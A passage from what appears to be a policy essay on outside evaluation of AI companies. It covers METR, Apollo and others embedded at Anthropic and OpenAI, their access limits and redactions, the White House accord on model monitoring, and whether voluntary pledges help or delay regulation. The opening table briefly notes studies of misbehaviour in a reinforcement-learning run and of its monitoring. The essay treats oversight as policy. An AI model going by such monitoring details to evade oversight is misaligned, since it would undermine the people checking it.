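| OpenAI | METR | Studies misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Examines models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

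Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

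Those redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and even a safety campaigner might want it kept secret. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and they can't check either. METR disclosed which findings depended on hidden evidence, so readers at least know where they are taking its word.

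OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", although Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, complained that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

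Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, a weaker commitment, without mentioning Altman's promise. That criticism is fair given the terms announced so far, but Altman set no deadline and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is too early to call the promise broken.

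Outside checks also depend on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the firings may make other employees more cautious.

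Financial ties can also make outside evaluators less independent. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic named it its first embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. An evaluator that depends on a company for other contracts has a reason to judge it leniently, and even one that doesn't may worry about whether it will be invited back.

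In the keeping condition, an evaluator raises p, the chance that someone notices a breach, but by less than one might expect. Suppose evaluators can examine 40% of a company's safety work, catch 90% of the breaches there, and explain three-quarters of those clearly despite redactions. The public then has a 27% chance of learning of a given breach (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.75). Wider access would raise this figure the most. The evaluators also cannot stop a release, so L, the company's loss, still depends on how customers, investors and governments react.

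### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government can't enforce it.

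The 2023 White House promises had no auditors, so the accord improves on them in that respect. But an audit's usefulness depends on the standard it applies. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had outsiders certify its members' procedures but not their emissions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is still relevant because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

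On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. These are conduct pledges with deadlines weeks away, so outsiders can soon check whether the companies have hired auditors, but not how good those auditors are.

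The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts adds that the task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

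### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that they are a normal early stage of regulation. Wildeford's main example, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before governments made them compulsory. Companies can adopt a pledge within weeks. If it works, legislators have evidence that a rule is practical, and if it fails, nobody has to repeal a law. Premature rules can also do harm. Wildeford cites American environmental reviews that have held up clean energy projects for years.

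AI safety frameworks have followed this path fairly closely. They began as individual companies' policies and became a joint pledge in Seoul, and California made them compulsory for large developers from 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence about a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state checks their claims. Some contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, though it also recommends that California strengthen its outside assessments and incident reporting.

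Courts can also give a pledge legal force. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent look at what similar companies do. If most AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, one that skips the tests will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. This gives companies some reason to keep a costly practice from becoming common. But a company that follows common practice can still be found negligent. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugboats carried them.

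Critics reply that pledges often take the place of a law for years. Binding limits came eleven years after the European carmakers' promise. In the experiments described earlier, modest voluntary programmes also reduced support for strict regulation, and the White House presented its accord as an alternative to federal legislation. European governments might not have agreed on a law in 1998, however, so the carmakers' case doesn't settle whether the pledge delayed one. The pledge also led the EU to set up a system for monitoring new cars' emissions, which made the law easier to write and showed that it was needed.

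Delay does more harm when a technology changes quickly. Wildeford notes that aviation regulators had decades to learn from practice and from crashes, whereas AI may advance too fast for that, and its worst accidents could be too large to learn from. Even someone who fully accepts the case for voluntary pledges could want a set date for legislators to decide whether to replace them. The Commission did something similar for cars when it reviewed the industry's progress, saw that it would miss its target, and proposed a law.

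### The risk that companies promise less

Legal force can also make companies less willing to make firm promises, even though a larger penalty would make those promises more reliable. Suppose a company could gain $2 million in goodwill by promising to complete outside tests before every release, and expects a 10% chance that it will break the promise. If a breach costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so the company makes the promise. If a breach costs $30 million, the expected loss is $3 million, so the company makes no promise or promises only to "aim" for the tests.

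The climate record suggests this happens. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory disclosure, and lawyers who once approved net zero pledges almost automatically now examine them closely. Some of this is healthy, because a promise that a company drops after legal review may never have been worth much. The harm comes when a company drops an ambitious promise that it would have tried to keep and might have partly achieved.

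AI companies have begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the EU's code, and sits alongside the company's older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This separation lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. But California may be unable to enforce the most demanding promises under SB 53, although the law against deceptive statements still applies to both kinds.

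Legislators can limit the problem by setting a minimum. If every large developer must test for the same dangerous abilities and disclose the results, no company can escape the duty by promising less, and a cautious company doesn't fall behind by making the promise. The EU's code comes closer to this than SB 53, which lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how much protection is enough. However, setting a minimum requires knowing what to demand. The carmakers' limits were easy to express in grams per kilometre, even if the test was poor, but there is no agreed equivalent yet for measuring the danger of an AI model.
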